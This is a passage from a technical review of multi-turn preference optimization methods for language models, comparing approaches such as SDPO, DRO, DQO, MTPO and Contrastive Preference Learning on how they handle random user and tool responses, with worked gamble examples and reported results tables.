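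The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that first learned to imitate GPT-4-turbo's sessions. In self-chat, a copy of the model plays the other character.

| Method | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, self-chat | Relationship, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 3.39 | 3.03 |
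| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 3.37 | 2.98 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 3.69 | 3.16 |

SDPO scores best in every column and also came first with a Mistral model. Kong and colleagues report a single test run, even though both speakers' replies are random. They say the scores are stable but do not report their spread.

ETO and DMPO used the same data here, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. Their scores differ by at most 0.05, including in the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the other speaker and in those with Mistral. DMPO's constraint therefore made no visible difference in the experiment with truly variable replies.

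The advantage of SDPO seems to come from its data. Winning sessions sampled from scratch had higher goal scores than those sampled from the middle (8.78 against 8.62 with five samples), yet models learned less from them. This supports the warning that a high score can come from the other speaker. However, SDPO also leaves irrelevant turns out of the loss, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Letting GPT-4o choose the segment length instead of fixing it at three messages raised the goal score from 8.40 to 8.56 in self-chat, but only from 8.10 to 8.13 in conversations with GPT-4o. Since nine in ten chosen segments had three messages, some of this gain may be chance.

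Segments of unequal length did worse, and in two runs the model collapsed and could no longer hold a conversation. In both of those runs, the rejected segment was longer than the preferred one, and the model did not collapse when the preferred segment was longer. Our explanation is that when the rejected segment is longer, the loss falls if the model makes all of its turns less probable, because the longer segment's probability drops more. Kong and colleagues instead take the results as support for their theory that Z must cancel. Equal lengths are a sensible precaution, even though the normalizer doesn't require them.

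Newer methods still handle randomness differently. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) neglects randomness in how actions are carried out, for simplicity. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) allows random transitions and adds Q-values to the objective, because judges compare only the final states and give no feedback on earlier turns. The paper tests only the single-turn version and leaves the multi-turn one for future work.

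## The case for estimating the missing term with a value function

The leftover term remains in the equation even with a different constraint or a shorter segment. Xiong and colleagues suggest handling random observations more directly by keeping the reward identity, estimating the leftover term, and putting the estimate into the loss.

### The adaptive margin

Xiong and colleagues describe the proposal in a few sentences and leave testing it to future research. Spelled out, it has four steps:

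1. Train a value network, which takes a history and estimates its soft value V. The Bellman equations supply the training targets, starting from the last turn, where Q is the reward of the finished exchange.
2. For each of the model's turns in the data, sample several observations that could have followed, and average the values of the histories they lead to. This estimates the expected next value.
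3. Subtract that average from the value of the history that actually followed, and add up the differences over all turns. The sum is the trajectory's estimated leftover term, C.
4. Add the winner's C minus the loser's C inside the sigmoid.

```
loss = −log σ( beta Σ_h log( π_θ(a_h^w|s_h^w)/π_ref(a_h^w|s_h^w) )
             − beta Σ_h log( π_θ(a_h^l|s_h^l)/π_ref(a_h^l|s_h^l) )
             + C^w − C^l )
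```

The added number is a margin, like the fixed one that Jung and colleagues subtracted, but it adapts to how lucky each exchange was.

Gamble A shows that the correction works. Its expected value is 0.5, so C is +3.5 after the good observation and −1.5 after the bad one. The safe action has no leftover term. As before, d is the difference in log-ratios between the gamble and the safe action, times beta (all calculations with the gambles in this section are worked here):

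```
good observation:   σ( d + 3.5 ) = σ(4)     if d = 0.50
bad observation:    σ( d − 1.5 ) = σ(−1)    if d = 0.50
```

The same d now fits both kinds of comparison, and it is the correct value rather than the −0.07 that the loss fitted without the margin. For gamble B, the margins are +1.5 and −3.5, and the loss fits the correct value of −0.50.

The margin works by changing how strongly each comparison affects training. Once d is near 0.50, a win after the bad observation pushes the gamble's probability up about 40 times as hard as a win after the good observation, which has little effect because the margin already predicts it.

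### What the estimate needs

The Bellman equations require the reward u(τ), which a dataset of comparisons doesn't contain. For math problems, a program can compute it by checking the answers. For conversations, an engineer would first have to fit a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid. Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This is harmless because the constant shifts the actual and expected next values equally, leaving their difference unchanged (derived here).

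The soft value is also hard to estimate by sampling. Cohen and colleagues drew 800 programs per problem from the reference policy just to estimate the value of the prompt, and they note that taking the logarithm of a sampled average biases the estimate. If 1% of programs succeed, the true value under Cohen and colleagues' rewards and beta is −0.40, but ten samples contain no success nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then −1 (calculated here). If more random observations follow, averaging exponentials over whole continuations would also bring back optimism bias, because observations need a plain average.

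Xiong and colleagues suggest that process reward models could provide rough values. These models score the steps of a solution, and one way to train them is to complete each unfinished solution many times and count how often the answer is correct. Xiong and colleagues point out that this method estimates Q without the KL penalty.

The extra observations have to come from outside the dataset. An engineer can often run a tool again, unless the call has side effects, such as issuing a refund. For users, the extra replies have to come from a simulator or a model trained to predict them. Each sample needs only one reply, because the value network estimates the value of the rest of the conversation.

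If a tool always returns the same output, all the samples match the recorded observation. The margin is then exactly zero, even if the value network is wrong, and the loss reduces to M-DPO (derived here). Estimating the expectation this way therefore adds no noise where no correction is needed.

Too few samples can make matters worse when observations do vary. Assume that the value network is perfect and that the engineer estimates gamble A's expected value from fresh observations:

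| Fresh observations per turn | Fitted value of gamble A |
|---|---|
| No margin | −0.07 |
| 1 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| Exact expectation | 0.50 |

Errors in the user model carry over directly to the policy. If simulated users give the good reply 50% of the time instead of 30%, the estimated expectation is 1.50, and the loss fits that value. The simulator then reintroduces the optimism that masking removed.

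*RTPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for tool-using agents, assumes that a tool's response depends on the executed call and not on the reasoning the model wrote before it. Where this holds, one set of sampled results could serve all turns that make the same call from the same situation, which might reduce the amount of sampling.

### Double sampling

A network could learn the expected next value instead of computing it from repeated observations. The obvious way is to square the gap between Q and the value of the one next state in the data, and make the average of these squares small. For a given history and action, that average splits into two parts (worked here):

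```
E( ( Q − V(s') )² )  =  ( Q − E( V(s') ) )²  +  variance of V(s')
```

Only the first part measures an error in Q. If V stays fixed during the update, the variance is constant, and the Q that minimizes the loss is the correct average. But if the same loss also trains V, training can reduce the variance by making the values of the possible next states more alike, which shrinks the differences the margin is supposed to measure.

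Suppose the loss for gamble A has two equally weighted parts: one pulls each value toward its observed reward, and the other compares Q with the next value. Training on both together gives the correct Q of 0.50, but values of 2.25 and −0.25 instead of 4 and −1. This halves the margins, and using them in the preference loss gives a fitted value of 0.01, which loses most of the benefit.

The variance term can be removed by sampling two independent next states, s' and s'', from the same state and action. The product of their gaps, (Q − V(s'))(Q − V(s'')), averages to the square of the mean gap, without the variance. Xie and colleagues avoided this double sampling by assuming deterministic transitions. Another solution, which needs only one next state, is to compute the target with a frozen copy of the value network, so that the update can't change V to fit Q.

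### Learning the values without pairs

Other researchers use a value network to train the policy directly. Xiong and colleagues name one such method as a model for theirs. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, propose Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), which learns from single responses with numerical rewards, such as a thumbs up or down. The loss squares the error in the single-turn formula for the reward:

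```
loss = ½ · ( r(x, y) − V(x) − beta log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )²
```

DPO needs pairs of responses to cancel the normalizer, whereas DRO trains a second network to estimate it. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and its value are the only solution if the data cover the same responses as the reference policy. Training can adjust the two networks separately and still reach that solution.

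The experiments compared DRO with KTO on a dataset of rated responses, using PaLM 2 as the judge. They didn't include DPO. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. Using one network for both the policy and the value would save memory, but it lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%.

DRO was designed for a single turn, but its squared error has an advantage over the sigmoid when outcomes are random. When DRO is applied to whole exchanges with gamble A and observations are masked, it fits the average reward and gets the correct 0.50 without a margin. In longer exchanges, it can still credit a later turn for earlier luck if the data come from a policy other than the one being trained (derived here). Avoiding this requires a value for each intermediate state.

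Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, add those values. Their method, DQO, treats each token as an action and trains the policy and a value network to make this gap small at every step:

```
V(s_h) + beta log( π_θ(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) − r(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1})
```

With one action per response, this is the DRO loss. Ji and colleagues assume deterministic transitions and write in a footnote that samples could approximate random ones. In their first version of the value loss, V appears on both sides, so random transitions would cause the double-sampling problem. Their final version uses frozen copies for the targets, so one observed next state per action is enough to get the right average (derived here).

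The DQO experiments used math problems and no tools. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the model chooses its most probable token at each step. For the AIME competition problems, the percentage is instead an average over 30 sampled answers. Rejection sampling means fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions.

| Method | Qwen, AIME 2024 | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH |
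|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 23.1 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 21.7 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 82.0 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 23.2 |
| DRO | 17.0 | 79.9 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 24.6 |
| DQO | 25.3 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 24.9 |

DQO came first in every column, though its lead of about one point on GSM8K could be chance. The experiments included no user or tool responses, so the results show that learning a value function can work well when transitions are fixed, but not whether it works when user responses are random.

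DQO's training targets can mix the estimated value of a nearby state with the actual rewards and penalties up to the end of the solution. It did best using only the actual rewards and penalties. When the targets instead used these for only about 20 tokens on average (calculated here) and relied on estimated values from there, Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 64.5% to 60.2%. With random users, targets that run to the end would also contain the randomness of every later turn, so the better choice might be different. *Iterative Policy Optimization* also favors complete returns, arguing that learning from estimated next values is resource-intensive and potentially unstable for language models. It says complete returns should suffice if a conversation doesn't have too many turns.

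The other detail comes from a wrong solution that Ji and colleagues examined step by step. The estimated value fell from 0.67 to 0.10 at the first mistake and then to almost zero, which they take as a sign that the network had learned to recognize errors. But at a later step it rose back to 0.47, although the solution still ended with the wrong answer. In a task with rewards of 0 and 1, an error of that size could be larger than the luck a margin is meant to remove.

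### MTPO

The theory in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* allows random observations. Its algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model or any hidden reward. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time after accounting for KL penalties.

MTPO defines Q through win rates. Q(s, a) is the probability that a conversation continuing from s with action a beats one that the current policy starts afresh from the prompt, minus the expected KL penalties. This probability averages over everything the user might write. Each round then updates the policy in every state (in the notation used here, with step size c):

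```
π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(beta·c) · π_t(a|s)^(1 − beta·c) · exp( c · Q_t(s, a) )
```

This is a mirror descent step, which raises the probability of actions with high Q while holding the new policy close to both the previous one and the reference. With c = 2/(beta(t + 2)), the main theorem bounds the distance from the equilibrium π* after t rounds:

```
KL( π* ‖ π_t )  ≤  32 · H · B² / ( beta² · (t + 1) )
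```

H is the number of turns, and B bounds the size of Q. The guarantee covers random user responses and holds for the last policy, not just for an average over rounds. But it assumes exact Q-values in every state, and its constant is large. With ten turns, beta at 0.1 and B at 1, the bound falls to 1 only after about 32,000 rounds (calculated here).

The version for language models estimates the values with a second network and leaves out the part of the update that keeps the policy close to its predecessor. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the models in the experiments.

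In the main experiment, a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student without being told how the student prefers to learn. Gemini Ultra judged pairs of complete conversations. The experiment tested the variant MTPO-τ, which compares against a mixture of the current and reference policies. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning and multi-turn RLHF, which learns a Bradley-Terry reward and then uses the same kind of update.

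| MTPO-τ's win rate | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Against supervised fine-tuning | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

MTPO-τ's win rate against multi-turn RLHF was only 58.8% when a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, was the judge. Both multi-turn methods also beat versions trained on judgments of single turns. The experiment didn't include M-DPO as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much the student's randomness would have hurt a model trained with the masked loss.

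The second experiment has a numerical reward, the price at which a simulated dealer sells a car. Ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the price reached 58.4. MTPO and multi-turn RLHF learned from a dataset of preferences instead. MTPO reached 58.6, but multi-turn RLHF reached only 53.2, even though the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. The margin proposal, like multi-turn RLHF, depends on a learned reward, and the five-point gap between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that errors in such a reward can matter.

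MTPO, however, maximizes win rates, which is a different problem from the one the margin solves. Gamble A wins only 48.3% of its comparisons with the safe action. With beta at 1, MTPO's equilibrium policy chooses gamble A 49.6% of the time and gamble B 50.4%. This is correct if the aim is to win comparisons, but the policy still slightly favors the gamble that loses on average. Multi-turn RLHF would learn a reward for each outcome, average the rewards, and value gamble A at 0.50. The choice between MTPO and multi-turn RLHF depends on whether judges' preferences reflect a reward worth averaging.

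In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026) continue the win-rate approach with a game in which each player tries to win across all steps of the conversation. They prove that their method gets within ε of an equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε.

### The loss of simplicity

Xiong and colleagues concede that with a value network, the distinctions between direct preference learning and classical reinforcement learning "become less clear." They had chosen direct methods because they considered reinforcement learning unstable and inefficient in its use of data. Computing the margin requires a value network, a way to sample user responses, and usually a reward model, in addition to M-DPO's two networks.

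Most of this extra work can be done before preference training, because the values in the leftover term belong to the optimal policy and don't change as the policy trains. An engineer could compute one margin per pair, store it, and then run M-DPO with two networks as before (derived here). However, the values after the first observation depend on how the optimal policy handles every later turn. If the exchange has one random observation followed by a closing turn, sampling closing turns from the reference policy is enough to estimate them. In a long conversation, finding them means solving most of the problem in advance.

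A more serious objection is that the preference pairs seem unnecessary. An engineer who has V and can average it over observations also has Q, and the formula for the optimal policy then gives the log-ratios directly. The pairs still help if the value network is imperfect. Suppose it places both outcomes of gamble A one point too low, at 3 and −2. The direct formula then values the gamble at −0.50. The margins depend only on differences in value between observations, so they remain +3.5 and −1.5, and the preference loss still fits the correct value of 0.50 because the comparisons supply the level. If the network instead underestimates only the good outcome, at 3 instead of 4, the preference loss gives 0.26 and the direct formula 0.20, so the pairs help much less.

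A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no implementation of the margin. The closest methods estimate similar quantities but use them in reinforcement learning. *RTPO* defines the value of a turn as an expectation over the next state, as the leftover term requires. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trains a network to estimate one value per turn. *ProAct* (2026) estimates action values by simulation and presents its estimator as an add-on for any reinforcement learning algorithm that needs state values. An engineer could use such an estimator to compute margins if it includes the KL penalty and can sample more than one reply to the same turn.

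## The case for comparing decisions instead of outcomes

The margin corrects a label for luck after the judge has given it. This correction might be unnecessary if judges looked at how well the model decided instead of how the exchange turned out. Such a judge would rate a sensible question the same way whatever the customer answered. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people judge this way more than researchers usually assume. If that is right, the M-DPO loss can stay as it is, because the mistake is in the assumption about what judges compare.

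### The advantage identity

Beta times the log-ratio of a turn equals Q minus V, the advantage A(s, a) of the model's action. This is true even with random observations, because Q already averages over them. The leftover term appeared only when the log-ratios had to add up to the reward of the exchange. That step is unnecessary if judges compare the advantages themselves:

```
summed-reward model:   P(w beats l) = σ( u(τ^w) − u(τ^l) )

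regret model:          P(w beats l) = σ( Σ_h A(s_h^w, a_h^w) − Σ_h A(s_h^l, a_h^l) )
```

Replacing each advantage in the regret model with beta times its log-ratio gives exactly the M-DPO loss. Since no values have to cancel, the two trajectories can have different prompts and lengths, and they can be fragments of longer conversations.

For two complete exchanges with the same prompt, a judge of outcomes compares the summed advantages plus the leftover term C, while a judge of decisions compares only the summed advantages (derived here). In the kettle example, the log-ratios gave the replacement exchange a 60% chance of being preferred to the refund without asking. That is correct for a judge of decisions, because asking was the better choice even though the customer's answer was inconvenient.

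### The regret model

Regret is the summed advantage with its sign reversed. Knox and colleagues begin with fixed transitions, where the regret of one step is the value of the state minus the reward and the value of the next state. With random transitions, this formula can give an optimal decision more regret than a bad one. They therefore add a term for the effect of chance:

```
fixed transitions:    V(s) − [ r + V(s') ]

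effect of chance:     [ r + V(s') ] − Q(s, a)

regret:               V(s) − Q(s, a)
```

Summed over an exchange, the middle line is the leftover term (derived here). The values that define this regret contain no KL penalty, so the regret matches the log-ratios exactly only if the judge's standard for good decisions includes the penalty.

One of their proofs uses a choice much like the gambles. A safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. A judge of outcomes who never makes mistakes always ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. The labels are therefore the same whether the prize is 9, which doesn't justify the risk, or 11, which does. A judge of decisions prefers the safe action when the prize is 9 and the risky action when it is 11, even if the risky action loses. If the judge of outcomes sometimes makes mistakes, the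 labels also show how large the differences between results are, because mistakes are more common when results are close.

Knox and colleagues also tested both models on small grids where some squares gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. For each setting, they used ten grids and 3,000 labeled pairs of three-move paths. They generated labels with each preference model, then used the same model to learn a reward function from those labels. The table shows the number of grids on which the resulting policy was close to optimal.

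| High and low reward | Regret, either kind of label | Summed reward, error-free labels | Summed reward, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 and −50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and −1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 and −1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret model never failed, which is good evidence that decision labels are more informative when outcomes are random. But a program that knew the true values generated the labels, so the result isn't evidence that people give such labels.

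### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), turned the regret model into a loss that trains the policy directly. CPL rewards high entropy (varied actions) instead of penalizing distance from a reference policy as DPO does, so the advantage is a constant times log π*. They mention that it extends to a KL penalty, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a KL version. Without discounting, that version is the M-DPO loss with observations masked (derived here). An engineer could therefore keep the M-DPO code and change only the instructions to judges.

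Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if judges follow the regret model and the data contain unlimited comparisons of every possible segment. A perfect fit must reproduce the difference in summed advantages for every pair. The proof then adds up the exponentials over all choices of the last action. Action probabilities in a state sum to one under both the true and the learned policy, so the last action drops out and the match also holds for segments one step shorter. Repeating this step extends the match to single actions. The proof doesn't require deterministic transitions. DPO is the special case in which both segments have one action and start in the same state.

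With limited data, many policies fit equally well, and some of them give high probability to actions that never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers the loss for policies that make the recorded actions probable. The loss then no longer matches the regret model exactly, but the learned policy is more cautious.

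The main CPL experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and the regret labels came from a well-trained agent's Q-function. With one comparison per segment and numerical descriptions of the scene, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. Another method, P-IQL, learns a reward function and then applies reinforcement learning. When learning from images, CPL trained 1.6 times as fast as P-IQL and had about a quarter as many parameters. These experiments show that the loss works on long segments if the labels follow regret, but they don't isolate the effect of random transitions.

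A smaller test used 100 or 500 human labels per dataset. Hejna and colleagues trained a model to predict these labels and used its predictions to label more pairs. CPL beat P-IQL on one hopping-robot dataset (109.1 to 88.6) but lost on one walking-robot dataset (48.3 to 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking-robot labels don't fit the regret model, because one person had assigned them by rules planned in advance. If so, the result illustrates how much CPL depends on what the judge compares.

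In 2023, Hejna and colleagues suggested multi-turn dialogue as an application but knew of no suitable preference dataset. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) has since applied regret to language models through RePO, a method with a closed-form update like DPO's. It argues that people judge a response against what the model could have done instead. That is plausible, but experiments are needed to test whether people also disregard luck.

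### Whether people judge the decision or the result

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. The participants had learned what each square cost or earned in dollars. The regret model predicted their choices better than summed reward did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing.

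But every move in this task had a fixed result. The two models disagreed because the drives were unfinished, so a van could have earned little so far but be close to its destination. Knox and colleagues note that the models make identical predictions for complete exchanges with the same start and fixed transitions. Their human data show that people consider where a path leads, but not whether people make allowances for bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

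Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people toward one model or the other in similar grid tasks. In one experiment they showed each path's regret or score next to it. In two others they taught participants to work out one of these numbers, then collected labels in the same task or a new one. They also tried changing only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

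The last experiment added randomness. A van that entered a tunnel came out of a randomly chosen tunnel, so entering one was worth the risk far from the destination but not close to it. The alternative to regret was the change in expected return, the reward so far plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position. For a complete exchange, this is the reward minus V(s_1), so it includes luck just as the summed-reward model does (derived here).

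The table gives the percentage of labels that agree with an error-free judge following each model.

| Experiment | People per group | Model | No steering | Steered toward the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | 39 to 43 | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| | | Summed reward | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Training, same task | 10 | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| | | Summed reward | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training, new task | 10 | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
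| | | Summed reward | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Question only | 9 | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| | | Summed reward | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Question only, random tunnels | 10 | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| | | Change in expected return | 67.8 | 69.4 |

Without steering, regret fit the labels better than summed reward did in all four experiments with fixed transitions. With random tunnels, the outcome fit them slightly better than the decision did, 67.8% against 65.9%. Ten people gave at most 500 labels in total, so each percentage has a standard error of at least 2 points (calculated here), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment does not support the claim that people naturally ignore luck, but it is too small to rule it out.

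Asking about better decision-making didn't clearly help either. Agreement with the regret model fell to 61.2%, while the loss, a second measure of fit, improved slightly. Neither change was statistically significant. The question meant to favor outcomes, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly improved the regret model's loss. An engineer therefore can't assume that a reworded question will have the intended effect.

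Training looks more promising, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it only with fixed transitions, so participants never practiced disregarding luck. The researchers taught regret through the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. With random transitions, a lucky tunnel would raise that score. In the new task, participants trained on regret also found it harder to focus than those trained on summed reward, and the researchers suspect that the method tired them.

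Judges of conversations face a harder task than these participants, who knew the exact value of every square. To judge a clarifying question on its merits, someone has to estimate how customers in general would answer it. The customer may be a poor judge of this because she knows what she wanted. If she wanted a refund, the question may look like a waste of time, even though it was sensible given what the model knew. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, stress that a user's goals and beliefs are hidden from the model. Because these differ from user to user, a judge who relies on them brings luck back into the label even while trying to assess the decision (derived here).

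### Judges who partly reward luck

Many judges may fall between the two models. Suppose a judge compares summed advantages plus half of the leftover term. Gamble A looks worth 2.25 after the good observation and −0.25 after the bad one. It wins 58% of its comparisons with the safe action, and the masked loss fits a value of 0.31. This is below the correct 0.50 but has the right sign, unlike the −0.07 from a judge who counts luck in full. The sign is right as long as the judge disregards at least about a tenth of the luck (all calculations for this section's gambles are worked here). Judges don't have to be perfect for M-DPO to improve, and instructions that lead them to discount luck a little more could be worthwhile.

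A separate reward model works better when it is uncertain what judges compare. If its input includes the observations, it learns rewards of 2.25 and −0.25 from the judge who counts half the luck, 4 and −1 from a judge of outcomes, and 0.50 in both cases from a judge of decisions. The rewards average 0.50 for all three judges, which is correct. This holds in general because the leftover term averages zero under every policy, whatever share of it the judge counts (derived here).

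*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines fitting a summed-reward model to labels that actually follow regret, which yields the optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues prove that using this advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In tests by Knox and colleagues with fixed transitions, fitting a summed-reward model to regret labels worked better than fitting a regret model to summed-reward labels. M-DPO with random users makes the second, more dangerous mistake if judges reward outcomes. It avoids the reward model and reinforcement learning, but it needs judges who compare decisions.

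### Comparing two replies in the same state

Judges have an easier task if the two exchanges share everything up to one turn. An engineer can stop a conversation, sample two replies from the model, and compare only those. Both replies start from the same state, so V(s) cancels:

```
beta log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) − beta log( π*(a'|s)/π_ref(a'|s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a')
```

This is ordinary DPO with the history as the prompt and Q as the reward. It is exact even when observations are random, as long as the label follows the difference in Q. The judge only has to decide which reply has the better expected outcome, rather than add up advantages over a long exchange.

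One way to get such a label is to hide everything after the two replies from the judge. This prevents her from rewarding luck, but she then has to predict what the user will do, and the policy learns her errors just as it would learn a simulator's. The user's response is hardest to predict after a clarifying question, which is why the MTPO paper argues for showing judges complete conversations.

The alternative is a rollout, in which the program continues the conversation from each reply to the end and the judge compares the results. With one rollout per reply, the label depends on luck again, and gamble A gets the same −0.07 as before.

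Averaging several rollouts before the comparison reduces the error. With two rollouts, gamble A gives an average of 4 with probability 0.09, 1.5 with probability 0.42 and −1 with probability 0.49:

```
win rate:       0.09 · σ(4) + 0.42 · σ(1.5) + 0.49 · σ(−1) = 0.564

fitted value:   log( 0.564/0.436 ) = 0.26
```

| Rollouts per reply | Win rate of gamble A | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | −0.07 |
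| 2 | 56.4% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| 8 | 60.6% | 0.43 |
| No limit | 62.2% | 0.50 |

Two rollouts are enough to correct the sign, and each further doubling of their number roughly halves the remaining error. The numbers for gamble B are the same but with the opposite sign.

Outcomes must be averaged before the judge compares them. If a judge labels eight pairs of single rollouts separately, the gamble still wins 48.3% of them, and the fitted value stays at −0.07. SDPO also samples several continuations, but it keeps the best one, which selects for luck instead of averaging it out.

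The limit of 0.50 also depends on how the label is chosen. A program that always picks the higher average would prefer gamble A 51% of the time with two rollouts and almost always with very many rollouts. The ranking would then be right, but the fitted value would grow without bound. The program can avoid this by choosing gamble A with probability σ(A's average − B's average), which gives the win rates in the table.

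Rollouts require a lot of computation. Suppose that a conversation has ten model turns and the engineer compares two replies at every turn, with eight rollouts from each reply. The continuations require 720 model turns, or 72 per comparison, while a pair of complete conversations requires 20 (calculated here). This may be practical when a program scores the results, but a human judge would have to read sixteen continuations for each label and estimate two averages. She might remember one striking success and forget the failures. As with the margin, the extra user replies must come from a simulator.

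Even unlimited rollouts measure the right quantity only if the model's later turns are good. Q is defined with the optimal policy writing those turns and with that policy's future KL penalties subtracted, but the engineer's rollouts use the current policy. If the current model handles replacements badly, asking the customer what she wants will look less useful than it would be with a better model. The engineer can subtract the penalties from each rollout's score, but has to run new rollouts as the policy improves to correct for poor later turns.

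## The case for resampling and regression with the current policy

New rollouts update the estimates of Q and also sample the conversations the current model would have. A preference dataset contains histories that an earlier model helped to write, and after some training the model writes different ones. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this mismatch covariate shift. They argue that a model can fit its training data well and still do badly in conversations it has shaped. On this view, fresh data from the current policy matters more than an exact reward identity, because even an exact loss provides little information about states missing from the data.

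### What fresh data repairs and what it leaves

Fresh data can fill gaps in coverage, such as a dataset with only one closing turn after a good observation. A model that samples its own conversations usually writes several closing turns, so the masked loss no longer gives a single one credit for a user response that was good by chance.

Fresh data also shows an action's value under the current model. If the model in the kettle exchange gets better at handling replacement requests, and the value of a history containing one rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the value of asking the question rises from 0.80 to 0.95 (calculated here).

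Resampling doesn't remove the leftover term, which averages zero under every policy but still passes through the judge's sigmoid. Gamble A wins 48.3% of its comparisons with the safe action whichever policy collects them. A new policy changes only how often these comparisons occur, so more rounds give a more precise estimate of the same wrong value, −0.07.

### M-DPO over three rounds

Xiong and colleagues resampled in each of their three training rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemma-1.1-it-7B solved.

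| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| After round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| After round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| After round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Three rounds, fixed reference policy | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Three rounds, samples only from the current model | 83.1 | 49.5 |

The Python interpreter is repeatable, so these runs measure the benefit of fresh data where the leftover term is about zero. Both scores rose in every round, but each round also used a new third of the 60,000 training problems. Separating the two causes would require training on the starting model's solutions to all the problems. *AIPO* (2024), which studies single responses, found that many rounds with little data each reached a higher peak than few rounds with more data, and that repeated rounds made responses much longer.

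The fixed reference scored 4.0 and 3.2 points lower, about three standard errors on each test (calculated here). But it also changes the objective, because a fixed reference penalizes the model for its total distance from the starting point, while an updated one penalizes only the distance covered in the current round. If the labels are exact and only one decision matters, three rounds with an updated reference and beta at 0.1 lead to the same policy as a single round with beta at 0.033 (derived here). Xiong and colleagues report the fixed reference only with beta at 0.1, so the tighter constraint may explain part of its lower score.

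A looser constraint wasn't always better. With an updated reference and beta at 0.01, the model improved most in the first round but finished at 81.7 and 50.1, compared with 82.8 and 49.7 with beta at 0.5. Xiong and colleagues think that a very low beta makes the solutions too similar, which leaves less to learn from in later rounds.

The best run also used some older data, taking 20 solutions per problem from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. With all 30 from the current model, the MATH score stopped improving in the third round. The difference between the two runs on GSM8K is small enough to be chance, and the 1.7-point difference on MATH is less than two standard errors. Still, the result fits the explanation that variety matters. The share of correct solutions rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, so solutions sampled only from the current model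 contain fewer mistakes.

Sampling more solutions per problem also improved coverage, from 60% of the problems in the first round with six samples to 92.5% with thirty. With six, the final scores fell to 82.0 and 49.2. But sampling can't supply solutions that the model never finds. Preference training made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. When Xiong and colleagues allowed more than 16 attempts per test problem, the trained models solved about as many as the starting model.

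### How repeated rounds can entrench an error

If label averaging gives an action the wrong sign, updating the reference makes the error grow. The masked loss values gamble B at +0.07, although its expected reward is −0.50. With beta at 0.1, one round changes the odds of taking it as follows (all calculations for the gambles in this section are worked here):

```
new odds = old odds · exp( 0.0686 / 0.1 ) = old odds · 1.99
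```

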